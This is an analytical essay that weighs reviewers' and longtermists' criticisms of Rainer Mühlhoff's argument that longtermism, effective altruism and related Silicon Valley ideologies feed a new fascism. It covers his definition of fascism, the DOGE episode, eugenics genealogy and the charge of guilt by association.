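# Criticisms of Rainer Mühlhoff's critique of longtermism, and his replies

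## What Mühlhoff claims about longtermism, effective altruism and fascism

Rainer Mühlhoff is Professor of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence at Osnabrück University in Germany. According to his *About* page, he has a first degree in mathematics and a doctorate in philosophy from the Freie Universität Berlin, and was a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute until March 2026. Since February 2025 he has argued that a set of ideas popular in Silicon Valley, including longtermism and effective altruism, helps connect the AI industry to a new fascism in the United States.

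Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how money and effort can do the most good. Julian Müller, in an essay for the online magazine feinschwarz.net, traces it to the early work of the philosopher Peter Singer and to experimental economists' methods for evaluating aid projects, which let donors rank charities by effect and cost. Longtermism, which grew out of effective altruism, is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Its critics worry partly about how much money it has. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a hostile essay, puts the funding committed to effective altruism in the billions of dollars.

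Longtermists give special weight to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. According to heise online's *Missing Link*, they reason that an event that kills everyone also prevents the lives of all who would have come later. By this reasoning, an out-of-control AI system ranks above climate change, which threatens "merely" civilisation. This is why they are interested in AI safety, the research and policy work meant to stop AI systems, especially advanced ones, from causing serious harm. The system that most worries or excites people in these circles is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual tasks.

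Mühlhoff adopts a grouping of movements that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres call TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

### The argument

Mühlhoff first made the case in an article published on 9 February 2025 on Verfassungsblog, a German site on constitutional law. The English version is entitled *The New Fascism Is Here*. He set out the full argument in a 160-page paperback, *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus* ("Artificial Intelligence and the New Fascism"), published in July 2025. Walli (2025), a political scientist at Innsbruck, and Mokre (2026), of the Vienna Chamber of Labour, quote and paraphrase the book closely in reviews that share its title.

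Mühlhoff's argument begins with what AI is. In *The Ethics of AI*, an open-access book that came out shortly before the paperback, Mühlhoff (2025) defines today's AI as a project that captures the cognitive skills people exercise when they use digital devices, not as an artificial mind inside a machine. The project makes those people, mostly without their knowledge, into components of the computation. For example, someone who tags a friend in a photograph is helping to train face recognition. Such data produces what he calls prediction power, the ability to estimate things that individuals have never disclosed, such as a pregnancy or a drug habit. Companies and agencies then treat people according to the estimate, which can help to make it true. An applicant turned down over a predicted risk of substance abuse is more likely to end up in circumstances where substance abuse develops.

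In the paperback this becomes the claim that AI is "essentially a technology for the accumulation, securing and exercise of power and control" (p. 35, in translation). Mokre illustrates the political side with unemployment benefits. An official who withdraws someone's benefit has to decide that person's case under rules, and the person can contest the decision. An algorithm relies on the past behaviour of a group it has assigned the person to. Mühlhoff calls this a shift from the individual decision to the *Fallwette*, a bet on the case, and from the citizen to the customer. Walli finds nothing new in this view of AI as power, but thinks the later steps of the argument depend on it. The view does not depend on any opinion about longtermism, so a reader could accept it without accepting the later steps.

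Mühlhoff connects the movements to AGI. According to Mokre, the book presents transhumanists as people who want to improve human bodies and brains through technology, extropians as believers in an exponential growth of intelligent order who want to steer human evolution, and singularitarians as people who expect a single explosion of intelligence. Rationalists apply Bayesian probability, a method of revising prior assumptions based on experience, to private and political decisions. Mühlhoff skips cosmism. The book presents effective altruism as a branch of charity that soon turned to remaking civil society on technocratic and free-market lines. It presents longtermism as an ethics that values a life in a thousand years as highly as a life now and expects expansion into the galaxy to produce vastly more lives, so that almost any present injustice becomes acceptable if it speeds the expansion.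 This is much stronger than the definition given above, since calling the far future "a key moral priority" leaves room for other priorities and for limits on what anyone may do in its name.

In Mühlhoff's account, a shared focus on AGI holds this mixed group together. Rationalists emphasize its dangers, longtermists its supposed inevitability, and transhumanists its possibilities. They may disagree about whether AGI will save or kill us, but they agree that it is the central issue.

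Mühlhoff also accuses the movements of elitism and of drawing on eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. In Walli's summary, the movements share a radically libertarian ideology that trusts technology to solve social problems and is, more or less openly, social Darwinist, treating society as a struggle in which the strong rightly win. Mokre reports that the book ties them to historical fascism mainly through modern eugenics, the rejection of democratic structures, and the use of future technological salvation to excuse extreme inequality. In Mokre's retelling, the eugenics charge names transhumanism and extropianism, while effective altruism is criticised for technocracy and longtermism for sacrificing people alive today.

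Mühlhoff links these ideas to Donald Trump through neoreaction, the anti-democratic thought of the writers Curtis Yarvin and Nick Land, also called the Dark Enlightenment. Yarvin wants to replace the democratic state with a "CEO monarchy", a dictatorship organised like a company. Mokre describes the theory's corporate mini-states as places where wealthy shareholders vote and everyone else is a customer without rights. Walli notes that the book counts the tech investor Peter Thiel and Trump's vice president, JD Vance, among Yarvin's admirers.

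Mühlhoff also points to ties of money and personnel. Mokre observes that adherents of the TESCREAL movements play only marginal roles in the technology business and the Trump administration, although their ideas influence both, and that the book therefore also relies on the merging of the largest technology investors with the government. If Mokre is right, the argument depends less on longtermism than a summary of the thesis suggests, since the alliance of Musk and Thiel with Trump would be just as real if neither of them had heard of longtermism.

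For Mühlhoff, the idea was put into practice in early 2025. On his inauguration day, Trump put Elon Musk in charge of a new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Mühlhoff describes how Musk's people got into the computer system of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, locked out part of the staff and installed loyalists. An email to 2.2 million federal employees announced drastic cuts and stricter loyalty criteria, and offered "deferred resignation" to anyone who disagreed. The team also took control of other agencies, including the one for international development. Over a weekend it gained access to the Treasury's central payment system, after the official in charge had refused and been forced into retirement. Mühlhoff considers this fascist because it targeted the state apparatus itself rather than any policy within it. In his view, Trump now had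 broad support from the economic elite and access to the infrastructure of the state, both of which he had lacked in his first term.

He then predicted that AI would take over much of the administration, with opaque systems deciding who loses benefits, who undergoes a police search and who may enter the country. He compared this with the Nazi regime's use of IBM punch cards and said the new element was prediction. In February 2025 he supported the forecast largely by asking, rhetorically, why else Musk would be sending his highly paid engineers. This is weak evidence, because staff cuts and the copying of data would also require engineers. The article also cites no longtermist or effective altruist plan behind DOGE, and bases the connection on beliefs that Mühlhoff attributes to Musk and men like him.

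The last part of Mühlhoff's argument is that hype about AI's future distracts the public from present harms. apabiz (2026), a Berlin archive that documents the far right, quotes his description of the public excitement about AI as a *schrilles Wechselspiel*, or shrill alternation, between visions of extinction by AGI and fantasies of salvation. He makes the argument most fully in *The Ethics of AI*, where he treats doomsday narratives and the promise that AI will solve everything as two forms of the same hype, which the industry helps to spread. In his view, both direct the public towards an imagined future and away from today's discrimination, surveillance and badly paid data work. In its announcement of the paperback, which Mühlhoff reprints in *New Book "AI and the New Fascism"*, Reclam asks why speculation about "salvation or annihilation through AI" distracts the public from real and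 present harms. The Berlin conference re:publica asks much the same question in *#rp26 speaker Rainer Mühlhoff*, its notice of his talk in May 2026. This argument does not depend on his claims about fascism, since talk of extinction could crowd out talk of welfare algorithms even if everyone who engaged in it were a convinced democrat.

### How strongly he puts it

Mühlhoff's most severe sentence is in the February article, where he writes that Thiel, Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen have for decades prepared and spread an ideology "disguised in pseudo-philosophical theories like longtermism, effective altruism, and transhumanism". He adds that this ideology is now showing itself as "a political force of racism, social Darwinism, and 21st-century eugenics". Mühlhoff criticises the theories themselves by calling them "pseudo-philosophical", so their academic defenders can hardly read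 the sentence as an accusation only against three rich men who used the theories as a respectable cover.

The thesis of the July book is more qualified. In the sentence Walli quotes from page 11, Mühlhoff attributes "fascistoid potential" to the politics of the alt-right, the American far right that organised largely online. He traces this potential to the synergy between alt-right politics and elitist technology ideologies, with AI as the linchpin. The German adjective *faschistoid* describes something that resembles fascism or leans towards it, and a potential may never be realised. On this wording, longtermism need not be fascist itself, but it is one of the things that make alt-right politics more dangerous.

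Mühlhoff used similar words at an event held by the data protection commissioner of the German state of Baden-Württemberg. According to *Philosopher*, heise online's report of the talk, he located the ideological roots of the AI elites in transhumanism and longtermism, and saw eugenic, elitist and anti-democratic tendencies in both. He found "a certain fascistoid potential" in the entanglement of technological salvation promises with the desire for political power. In this account, he links longtermism to eugenics more directly than in Mokre's summary of the book, and again attributes the fascist element to a combination of factors.

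A critic who answers only the February sentence is therefore answering Mühlhoff's harshest and least argued wording, a passing remark in an article about the seizure of government computers. The book's claim about synergy is harder to refute because it is a weaker claim. It is much easier to show that two things strengthen each other than that one is a mask for the other.

### Whether the charge covers AI safety research

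The February article does not name AI safety, and neither review reports that the book accuses the field of fascism. The closest either comes is a remark in Mokre's summary that rationalists concentrate on the dangers of AGI. Rationalism is one of the seven movements accused, and the accusation covers AI safety researchers only if they are also rationalists or effective altruists.

*The Ethics of AI* contains more relevant material, although its index has no entry for longtermism, effective altruism, TESCREAL, AI safety or fascism. In it, Mühlhoff discusses two problems that safety researchers regard as central: the control problem, of keeping a very capable system under human control, and the value alignment problem, of making its decisions accord with human values. He places both under "machine ethics", a field that in his view mistakes AI for an autonomous agent. He argues that this mistake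 underlies "fantasies of 'AI takeover'" (p. 20) and that the field "distracts from the pressing impacts AI already exerts in the present". He later says that he will sidestep the alignment problem (p. 32). In the closing manifesto he argues that the actors who need aligning are the companies that build and deploy the systems, and that the way to align them is regulation (p. 175). On his web page for the text, *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, he writes that AI ethics must "move beyond debates of alignment". An endnote mentions the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, but only as the occasion on which the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promoted the term "frontier AI". Mühlhoff adds that Musk attended.

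Mühlhoff sharply criticises the central questions of AI safety as misconceived and distracting. He does not allege complicity in fascism in these passages, though a reader could draw that conclusion by reading the two books together.

### Later editions, and who objects

The paperback won the Friedrich Ebert Foundation's prize for the political book of 2026, and by 10 November 2026 it had spent 50 weeks on the *Spiegel* bestseller list, counting both German editions. The second edition appeared on 12 June 2026 and has 211 pages. Mühlhoff describes it as fully updated and expanded but does not list the changes. Walli and Mokre quote the 2025 wording.

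A French edition followed in September 2026. The lesen.de listing for the English edition, *AI and the New Fascism*, translated by Ali Jones for Pluto Press, gives a publication date of 20 November 2026. The advertising for the English edition makes bolder claims about longtermism and fascism. Reclam's announcement of the German book does not mention longtermism, whereas the blurb on Adlibris' page for the English edition calls AGI and longtermism "speculative phantasms" and links both to the eugenic ideologies of the early twentieth century. It also says that Silicon Valley and the far right have already produced a new form of fascism, while Mühlhoff's 2025 thesis was about a potential for one. Because publishers write blurbs, this one is weak evidence that Mühlhoff has hardened his own position.

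The critics who name Mühlhoff are book reviewers, and their reviews are mostly favourable. Walli and Mokre both welcome the attention he draws to the technology elite, but find his account of fascism too slight. That account uses three marks of fascism: hostility to democracy, readiness for violence and the use of technology as an instrument of power. Longtermists have directed their published defences mainly at Torres, who was already calling longtermism an ideology in 2023, in Menhard's interview *An odd and peculiar ideology*. Because Mühlhoff adopts the TESCREAL account, many of those defences also apply to him, but only where he repeats the claims they dispute. They don't rebut his argument about DOGE, which is not part of Torres's account.

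## Is his definition of fascism too broad?

Mühlhoff sets out three marks of fascism on pages 118 and 119 of the book, which Walli lists as a rejection of democracy and equality, a disposition to use violence, and the use of technology as an instrument of power. Whether these are the right marks is a question of definition. The answer affects what a reader may conclude from calling something fascist, but not whether Yarvin influenced Vance or whether longtermists helped Musk.

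In the February 2025 article, Mühlhoff describes the marks of fascism more fully. The first is political action that aims to destroy the rule of law, orderly administration and parliamentary democracy. A fascist in this sense wants to end the competition between political positions, rather than hold an extreme position within it. The second is a personal propensity for violence and malice, which may show in speech, the media or politics as well as in physical acts. He sees this propensity as based on a hierarchical view of humanity, in which life is a permanent struggle and the strong may deny others the right to exist. The third is the "cunning enlistment of the latest technology as an instrument of power", often through collaboration between industry and the regime.

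The article also calls fascism a "psychological and character disposition" of the people who practise it. The book's last chapter gives this idea more weight, describing fascism, as Mokre quotes it, as "a character disposition and its political mode of operation" (in translation) rather than a particular political system. Mokre takes this to mean that fascism exists when people with anti-democratic, violent and technophile dispositions have the power to act on them. This definition is hard to apply to longtermism, because only people have characters. On this account, a theory about the moral weight of future people could attract fascists or give them excuses, but it could not itself be fascist.

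### What the marks leave out

Walli calls the definition elegant because it is slim, and then lists what it omits. Hannah Arendt wrote about fascism's totalitarian structure of power, Emilio Gentile about the way it made politics sacred for the masses, and Roger Griffin about the wish for national rebirth. The book discusses none of this. Its account of fascism relies on essayistic works by Umberto Eco, Paul Mason and Michela Murgia, and largely passes over decades of research.

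Griffin's absence matters most. In *Digitaler Faschismus und digitaler Kapitalismus*, Fuchs (2026) reviews the definitions that scholars cite most often. Griffin's is "palingenetic ultranationalism", an extreme nationalism that promises the nation's rebirth, and Stanley Payne's is close to it. Roger Eatwell lists charismatic leadership, collectivism, nationalism, violence, anti-liberalism and a third way beyond socialism and capitalism. Robert Paxton describes a mass party of nationalist militants, obsessed with their community's decline, who work uneasily with traditional elites and give up democratic liberties to pursue internal cleansing and foreign expansion. All four definitions include nationalism, which is missing from Mühlhoff's marks of fascism, although he mentions "nationalist myths" when describing the alt-right in his February article.

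When an interviewer asks Griffin in hpd's *Faschismusexperte* (2026) what separates a fascist from other right-wing authoritarians, he still starts with the belief that a nation was once great and could be great again.

If nationalism is essential to fascism, much of Mühlhoff's material falls outside the definition. Yarvin's corporate mini-states hardly amount to a national rebirth, and longtermism is clearly excluded because it is concerned with humanity as a whole. An article in the political monthly Blätter (2025) starts from the same mismatch, noting that German nativists who like their food natural admire men who want brain chips and intergalactic rockets. A defender of Mühlhoff could reply that this is why scholars need a new definition, since one that fits only the nativists will misdescribe their alliance with these men. Walli partly supports this reply. He considers the emphasis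 on technology the book's main strength, because earlier theories of fascism neglected technology as an instrument of total control.

### What they let in

Mokre objects that Mühlhoff's marks of fascism cannot distinguish fascist movements from other right-wing movements, or even right from left. He writes that Mühlhoff uses "violence" to mean violence outside the state's monopoly on force. But states also use physical force, exclusion and imprisonment against political enemies, and the difference between state and fascist violence blurs once fascists control the state. Mokre also considers the mark about technology vague, because democratic governments use technology as an instrument of power too.

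The complaint about right and left depends on how the first mark is worded. Mokre shortens it to "anti-democratic", whereas Walli's version includes the rejection of equality. Norberto Bobbio, an Italian political theorist whom Fuchs quotes, distinguished people on the left, who believe that humans are more equal than unequal, from people on the right, who believe the reverse. A defender of Mühlhoff could therefore reply that, on Walli's wording, a one-party communist state with a secret police and face recognition would not fully have the first mark, at least judging by what it professes.

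It does not answer the other part of the objection. A military junta that despises equality, shoots its opponents and keeps computer files on dissidents has all three marks, even if it has no mass movement and no vision of national rebirth. Many scholars would call it a non-fascist dictatorship. Fuchs draws finer distinctions. In his scheme, authoritarians use violence as a means and tolerate limited elections, while fascists glorify violence and organise terror. Right-wing extremists justify violence against imagined enemies but often go no further than rhetoric and symbols. Mühlhoff's second mark groups these extremists with fascists because it counts violence in speech and in the media.

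Mokre also says the definition leaves out economic interests and class conflict. He thinks the book describes an important precondition of fascism, the fusion of a powerful group of capitalists with fascists who have a mass following, but says Mühlhoff does not connect it with the theories that analysed such fusions. Walli similarly suggests that a neo-Marxist theory would have suited the subject. This is partly a disagreement between schools of thought. Fuchs makes the same complaint about Griffin, Payne and Paxton, and cites Max Horkheimer's 1939 dictum that anyone unwilling to talk about capitalism should also keep quiet about fascism.

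The February article is less open to this criticism than the three marks are. In it, Mühlhoff writes that the destructive impulse in today's American variant of fascism serves fascist actors' self-enrichment. He also counts the economic elite's backing for Trump among the conditions for fascism. He says executives gave this backing because they realised they could profit by cooperating. This account includes economic interest, though it isn't a class analysis.

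Mokre says that Mühlhoff's account of fascism as a disposition departs from most analyses, especially those of the left, which concentrate on hostility to the labour movement, the disenfranchisement of minorities, and the interplay of a leader with a mass movement. The account does have respectable precedents. As Fuchs recounts, Erich Fromm described an authoritarian personality that is aggressive towards the defenceless and sympathetic towards the powerful. In 1950 Theodor Adorno and colleagues published a questionnaire to measure it, the F-scale, whose longest version had 78 questions. These researchers had answers from the people whose characters they described, whereas Mühlhoff infers character from the public conduct of politicians and businessmen, which is much less reliable. Fuchs also cautions that authoritarianism at one level, such as the individual, need not lead to authoritarianism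 at the next.

In *Warum Rainer Mühlhoffs KI-Faschismus-These nicht überzeugt*, Kremers (2026), the least friendly reviewer, is willing to forgive an idiosyncratic definition. But he objects that Mühlhoff's warning sounds urgent because of the historical associations of the word "fascism". If the word covers every ideology that is anti-democratic, violent and keen on technology, readers can no longer assume the same urgency. Mühlhoff then needs a separate argument for it, and Kremers finds none in the book. He adds that the technology elite's ideologies differ so much that even this broad concept fits them only in part.

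I think Kremers's first point is the most damaging of these objections, because it applies even if Mühlhoff is free to define his terms as he likes.

 

The vagueness also creates a practical problem. Following Mason, Mühlhoff wants the left and conservatives to defend the rule of law together by identifying and isolating anti-democratic forces. Mokre cannot tell whether this means a coalition against fascists or a barrier against everyone to the left and right of the established parties.

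### The marks applied to three cases

Mühlhoff's test case is DOGE. On his description, it has the first mark, since Musk's team set out to take over the administrative apparatus. It plainly has the third. The second, violence, is harder to establish. The article describes intimidation, lockouts and a forced retirement, which count as violence only because Mühlhoff's definition of it includes malice in politics. Mokre reads him as meaning force outside the state's monopoly. By that definition, DOGE does not qualify on this evidence, because it acted under an executive order. Kremers notes that DOGE was officially wound up in early July 2026, but this doesn't settle whether it was fascist in Mühlhoff's sense, because the first mark concerns aims, not success.

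Alani Golanski applies a stricter definition of fascism to much the same events and reaches a different conclusion. *Sliding into Quasi-Fascism?* (2025), published on Verfassungsblog less than six weeks after Mühlhoff's article appeared there, proposes six groups of factors, including resistance to judicial review, a nationalist division of people into friends and enemies, refusal of an orderly transfer of power, and a leader with an aura of near-infallibility. Golanski concludes that commentators who avoid the word "fascist" for Trump's government are "currently correct", but warns that the dismantling of the administration could lead to "quasi-fascism". Golanski also discusses "competitive authoritarianism", a rival label from the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way for a system in which elections can still change the government and courts can still check it, but doubts that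 either safeguard is secure.

A democratic government that uses AI to watch its citizens may still hold elections, obey its courts and not treat some people as naturally inferior. Such a government lacks the first two marks of fascism. It has the third under Mühlhoff's short wording, but might not under the longer wording of the February article, where he ties the technology to "destructive political goals". The longer wording protects democracies from the charge of fascism, but it also makes the third mark depend on the first, so technology does little to identify fascism on its own.

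An academic longtermist who defends elections has none of the marks of fascism, since such a person accepts democracy, advocates no violence and controls no technology of power. Being willing to put future people's interests ahead of those of people alive today is not a rejection of equality either. Even on the book's hostile account, longtermism counts future lives the same as present ones, whatever one thinks of the consequences. A longtermist who would suspend elections or sacrifice people to speed up space settlement would be a different case.

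One mark is not enough to call a movement fascist. The February article does not say how many are needed, but Walli joins the three with "and", and Kremers reports that the three together are enough for a diagnosis. If technology alone were enough, almost every modern state would be fascist. Though broad, the definition therefore does not cover academic longtermists, and Mühlhoff needs the claim about synergy with the alt-right to include longtermism.

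### His answers

Mühlhoff gave most of his answers before the reviewers raised their objections. He writes on page 13, in a sentence Walli quotes, that "The aim of this book is not to define fascism". This is a fair reason not to expect a complete theory, but he should still say what he means by "fascism", since the book's main thesis is about "fascistoid potential" and, as Walli observes, Mühlhoff ends up needing a theory of fascism anyway.

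In the February article, Mühlhoff calls it "futile to engage in purely conceptual debates" about whether Trump's regime is fascist, and says that a new fascism need not look like Nazi Germany. This is a good answer to anyone who expects fascism to look as it did in the 1930s. Golanski cites a similar warning from Arendt, that definitions can leave people unprepared for changing realities. But Mühlhoff's answer doesn't help with Walli and Mokre's question, which is how to tell fascism from other attacks on democracy.

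The book comes closest to answering this objection in a passage that Kremers reports. Mühlhoff knows that many people regard "fascism" as a worn-out fighting word, and that his use of it goes well beyond Mussolini and Hitler. He replies that too much is at stake, and that anyone who defines fascism too narrowly risks recognising its ideological precursors too late. This is a good reason to watch for precursors but a weaker reason to call them fascism, because a precursor may develop into something else or into nothing. The phrase "fascistoid potential" distinguishes a precursor from fascism itself, whereas the February article says of the new movement that "it is still fascism".

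Other writers have tried a compound term. Deimann (2025), in *Techno-Faschismus*, uses his title word for a new form of authoritarianism in which technology oligarchs such as Musk play a leading part. The term at least distinguishes this from historical fascism, but it still carries the moral weight of the word "fascism", so Kremers's objection would apply to it too.

Mühlhoff has had several opportunities to respond since Walli's review. In *Ethics and Social Philosophy of the Digital Society*, he lists a television discussion, "New Fascism", broadcast by NANO Talk on 9 April 2026, in which he appeared with Oliver Nachtwey and the historian of fascism Sven Reichardt. Ten days later, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ) published an interview with him on whether AI threatens American democracy. Guest lists and headlines do not show whether he answered the objection on either occasion.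 His page about the book also lists reviews by Hendrikje Schauer, in the newspaper *taz* in September 2025, and Bastien Dratwa, on the site Soziopolis in February 2026, but not those by Walli, Mokre or Kremers.

The summary of a later interview, *Tech-Konzerne liefern autoritären Staaten die KI zur Überwachung ihrer Bürger* (Glösel, 2026), describes the new fascism as more a process than a mere ideology, which suggests where Mühlhoff's emphasis now lies. This fits his early refusal to treat fascism as a precisely defined system, but is harder to reconcile with the claim that it is a disposition of character, because a process that happens to a society is not a trait of a person. Calling fascism a process also doesn't narrow the concept. If fascism is a process, a longtermist's stated beliefs cannot settle whether longtermism contributes to it, and Mühlhoff has to show what longtermists or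 their ideas did.

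## Does he condemn longtermism by association?

Guilt by association is the fallacy of condemning an idea because objectionable people hold it or stand near those who do. Mühlhoff's February 2025 article invites the charge, because it goes from the conduct of a few rich men to a verdict on the theories they are supposed to favour. The suspect inference runs as follows:

1. Musk and Thiel promote longtermism and related ideas.
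2. Musk and Thiel are helping an authoritarian project.
3. So longtermism and the related ideas are fascist in tendency.

The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. Musk also promotes electric cars, but that does not make electric cars fascist. The argument needs another premise about the ideas themselves. Mühlhoff could say that longtermism inherited its assumptions from eugenics, but he would have to trace them through texts and people. He could say that longtermism permits authoritarian acts, which he would have to show from the philosophers' own arguments. Or he could say that powerful people use longtermism to justify what they do, for which he would need cases where someone did so and benefited from it.

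One scene from the book shows the limits of arguing from personal ties. On 20 February 2025 the Argentine president, Javier Milei, handed Musk a gilded chainsaw at a conservative conference near Washington, and Musk called it the chainsaw for bureaucracy. According to Kremers, Mühlhoff treats this as the model case of a new alliance between the technology elite and the political right. The scene is good evidence of an alliance but no evidence about longtermism, because a libertarian can want to shrink the state without having any view of the far future.

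Mokre still gives a good reason for studying such ties. He praises the book for showing how libertarian and fascist ideas become connected when their powerful representatives and beneficiaries work together, and he compares it with historical work by Clara Mattei and Ishay Landa. Anyone who wants to know how fascists gain power has to ask who helped them. But the answer identifies a coalition, and members of a coalition often hold ideas that the others neither share nor need.

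### Descent from eugenics

Mühlhoff takes his genealogy from *The TESCREAL bundle*, a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres in the journal First Monday. They argue that the drive to build AGI is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Transhumanism is the main link. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word, was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres hold that the later movements grew out of transhumanist circles and share members, money and a vision of utopia with them. They also claim that the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics survive among people building AGI, and that these people produce systems that harm marginalised groups while speaking of safety and the benefit of humanity.

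The second claim matters more than the first. Karl Pearson was a committed eugenicist, but social scientists still use his correlation coefficient without adopting his politics. An idea's shameful origins are a reason to check whether it retains assumptions from them, but a critic still has to identify those assumptions.

Similarities to eugenics are fairly easy to find in transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings, but harder to find in longtermism. Torres points to the early work of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to define existential risk. Bostrom published it in a periodical that had recently been called the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and on Torres's reading he counted any event that would stop humanity from creating a posthuman civilisation as an existential catastrophe. If a movement's central concept assumes that people ought to be replaced by something better,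 comparing the movement with eugenics is at least a comparison of ideas.

Later longtermists changed the concept. Haydn Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, points out that the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential and leaves open what that potential is for. Ord proposes a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity would decide this question before attempting radical enhancement or large-scale settlement of space. If people then chose to remain human and stay on Earth, longtermists need not regard that as a catastrophe.

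The eugenics argument therefore has some force against Bostrom's early formulation and much less against Ord's. Mühlhoff would need to say which one he means. According to Mokre, the book makes the eugenics charge against transhumanism and extropianism, so the charge applies to longtermism only through its association with them.

### What longtermism permits

Torres had also criticized the content of longtermism itself, in a short book and two essays. Two longtermists replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. This exchange took place years before Mühlhoff's book, but it is relevant because he relies on Torres's picture of longtermism.

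Belfield grants that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but says that they do not apply to Ord or the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Torres had said that longtermism depends on total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, which implies that adding happy people improves the world. Belfield replies that Ord also bases concern for the future on conservatism, virtue ethics and obligations to the past. He adds that the argument for longtermism does not require quadrillions of simulated minds, because there would still be trillions of future people if humanity stayed on Earth until the planet became uninhabitable.

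Belfield's view of surveillance is almost the opposite of what Mühlhoff's account of these movements would lead one to expect. Bostrom had explored whether mass surveillance might be necessary if individuals could build enormously powerful weapons. Belfield objects that the main dangers have come from state militaries and large companies, and that prevention should concentrate on them. A longtermist who accepts this has a reason to oppose a merger of Musk's companies with the American state.

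The reply has a weak point, though. Belfield rejects mass surveillance because its benefits would be too small to justify its downsides. If individuals did become that dangerous, the same reasoning could support it. Belfield also treats the objection that longtermists would have to commit mass murder to prevent extinction as an old problem for every theory that judges acts by their consequences. That is true, and it shows that longtermism is no worse than those theories, but it does not limit what anyone may do, so the limits have to come from elsewhere, such as a belief in rights.

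Torres accused longtermists of treating a minute reduction in risk as equal to saving thousands of people now alive. Belfield answered that the numbers are larger. Ord puts existential risk this century at one in six, and good policies might reduce it by between 1 and 10 per cent. A commenter under Belfield's post, who had put Torres's essay on a longtermism syllabus, pointed out another problem with this answer. Donors cannot buy a good policy, but they can spend perhaps $50 million to make an arms control regime slightly more likely. For them the reduction may well be tiny, and they do have to weigh it against lives they could save today. This part of Torres's complaint still holds, and it is the part closest to Mühlhoff's complaint that longtermism sacrifices people alive today.

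In the other reply, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom then directed in Oxford, accused Torres of misdescribing longtermism by quoting selectively. Torres cited Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four, but left out his qualification that this holds "for standard utilitarians". Torres had also emphasized a passage in Nick Beckstead's 198-page doctoral thesis, which suggests that saving a life in a rich country matters more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because of its effects on later generations. The researcher answered that other things are far from equal, because a donation saves many more lives in poor countries. Beckstead himself was donating part of his income as a graduate student to charities there.

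Torres replied that the criticism targets a view, not the private conduct of the people who hold it. Torres argued that a theory is wrong if it gives a terrible answer in principle, even if practical facts prevent anyone from acting on it. In Torres's variant of the trolley problem, a trolley can either run over one living person or take another track and, through a complicated chain of causes, prevent five possible people from ever being born. Someone who counts possible lives like actual ones should kill the living person. Torres considers that monstrous, because nobody suffers by not being born.

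This argument addresses the doctrine itself, and its strength does not depend on whether any billionaire has read Beckstead. Torres also noted that the researcher was defending an employer's views, but that is an argument from association and does not strengthen the argument about the doctrine.

The trolley case refutes, at most, those longtermists who value possible lives in this way. One can also care about the far future because the people who will live then, whoever they are, will be able to suffer. Even the version that Torres attacks is quite different from fascism. It might permit a terrible act in an emergency, but it does not rank people by worth or give any group a natural right to rule. To support the book's claim that longtermism excuses almost any present injustice, Mühlhoff would have to address Ord's and Belfield's versions. Mokre observes that the book covers its many topics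 by drawing on two or three like-minded authors for each, which keeps it short but is a poor way to learn how the other side would answer.

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School, condemns longtermism at least as firmly as Mühlhoff does, without citing who longtermists associate with as evidence. In *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism*, published in the journal Radical Philosophy in 2023, she objects to its habit of judging from an abstract standpoint outside any society. She argues that longtermism therefore hides the political and economic arrangements that cause suffering now, and so helps to preserve them. Longtermists can dispute this, but they cannot dismiss it as guilt by association. However, her argument supports Mühlhoff's critique only in part, because she accuses longtermists of protecting existing capitalism, most of which has operated under elected governments.

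### Use as a justification for power

A harmless theory can be useful to dangerous people, so Mühlhoff could concede everything Belfield says about Ord and still be right about Musk. This premise best fits Mühlhoff's thesis of a synergy between technology ideologies and the alt-right.

There is some evidence for it. In August 2022 Musk recommended MacAskill's longtermist book *What We Owe the Future* as a close match for his own philosophy. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) reports that when Musk's company SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026, its pitch to investors rested largely on the claim that the industry was close to AGI. According to Maréchal, this claim comes with the idea that AGI will solve all of humanity's problems, so building it quickly and at any cost is a moral imperative.

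That moral argument serves one man's fortune, and a fortune of that size is political power. But selling shares is not an attack on democracy, and the demand for speed contradicts what longtermists who worry about AI usually ask for. A stronger example would be officials defending the seizure of a government system, or the firing of its staff, by appealing to future generations. Mühlhoff's account of DOGE contains no such appeal, and people have long purged administrations without invoking longtermism.

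### Who belongs under the label

Mokre calls the precise overview of TESCREAL one of the strongest points of Mühlhoff's book. But he considers TESCREAL's adherents marginal in both the technology business and the Trump government, and says the book leaves open how much these ideologies matter in society.

Others would dispute the first half of that. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls the AI company Anthropic "basically an EA organization", on the grounds that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the first effective altruists. Torres expects its stock market listing to bring the movement billions of dollars. Maréchal writes that the beliefs behind the hype about AGI are no longer confined to the fringes of the industry. Neither observation shows that there are effective altruists in the Trump government, where Mühlhoff most needs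 to find them. And Maréchal mainly finds in mainstream debate the conclusion that AI will transform work, the economy and world politics, which people can believe without belonging to any of the seven movements.

Mühlhoff skips cosmism, which Mokre describes as the doctrine that humanity has a mission to spread intelligence through the universe. Mokre notes that hardly anyone can say who the cosmists are supposed to be, and that critics of the people who write about TESCREAL have said so publicly. The omission does little to weaken an argument about Musk and Trump, but it suggests that Mühlhoff took over a ready-made list instead of asking which movements his case required.

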